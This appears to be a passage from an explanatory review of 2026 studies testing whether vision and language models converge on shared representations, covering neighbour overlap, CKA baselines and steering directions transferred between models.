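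Later in 2026, You, Jang and colleagues found in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the agreement extends beyond local structure. They linked all the items in each model with the shortest possible tree and counted the links that two models shared. More capable models shared more links. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to match, so strictly that a 1% mismatch cut a link's contribution to 37%, only about 6% of the score remained. That is a very strict requirement for models trained on different kinds of data. But the trend with capability also weakened as the requirement became stricter, which is better evidence that distances don't converge in the same way.

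Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that the original comparison used only 1,024 items. In such a small set, a car may have the same nearest neighbour in both models because there is only one other car. With millions of items, the nearest neighbour in the vision model can be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption about the same make of car. For one pair of models, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours compared grew with the set, so the models share broad categories.

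Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend levels off for recent language models. However, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the trend continues if the captions are clean and informative enough. Vision and language models still agree much less with each other than models of the same kind do.

Some of the similarity may not come from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models had a CKA score of 0.864 and trained ones only 0.612. Width can inflate CKA, but the comparison shows that a high score alone is not evidence of shared knowledge.

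Changing a model's internal signals is a more direct test. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) examines the direction in a model's internal signals that most increases its tendency to output a given word. These directions mostly match between language and vision models after a single rotation. When the researchers took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to a vision–language model's signals for one region of an image, the model named a different object in that region. Vision–language models are often built from language models, so this result is less surprising than it would be in a network trained only on images.

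*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but adds that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. How much this matters depends on what a theory is meant to predict. The theory of word embeddings predicts the inner products between words, and a theory that precise could not apply unchanged to models that agree only on which items are neighbours. The laws for loss and sharpness require much less agreement, because two networks can follow the same law without having similar representations.
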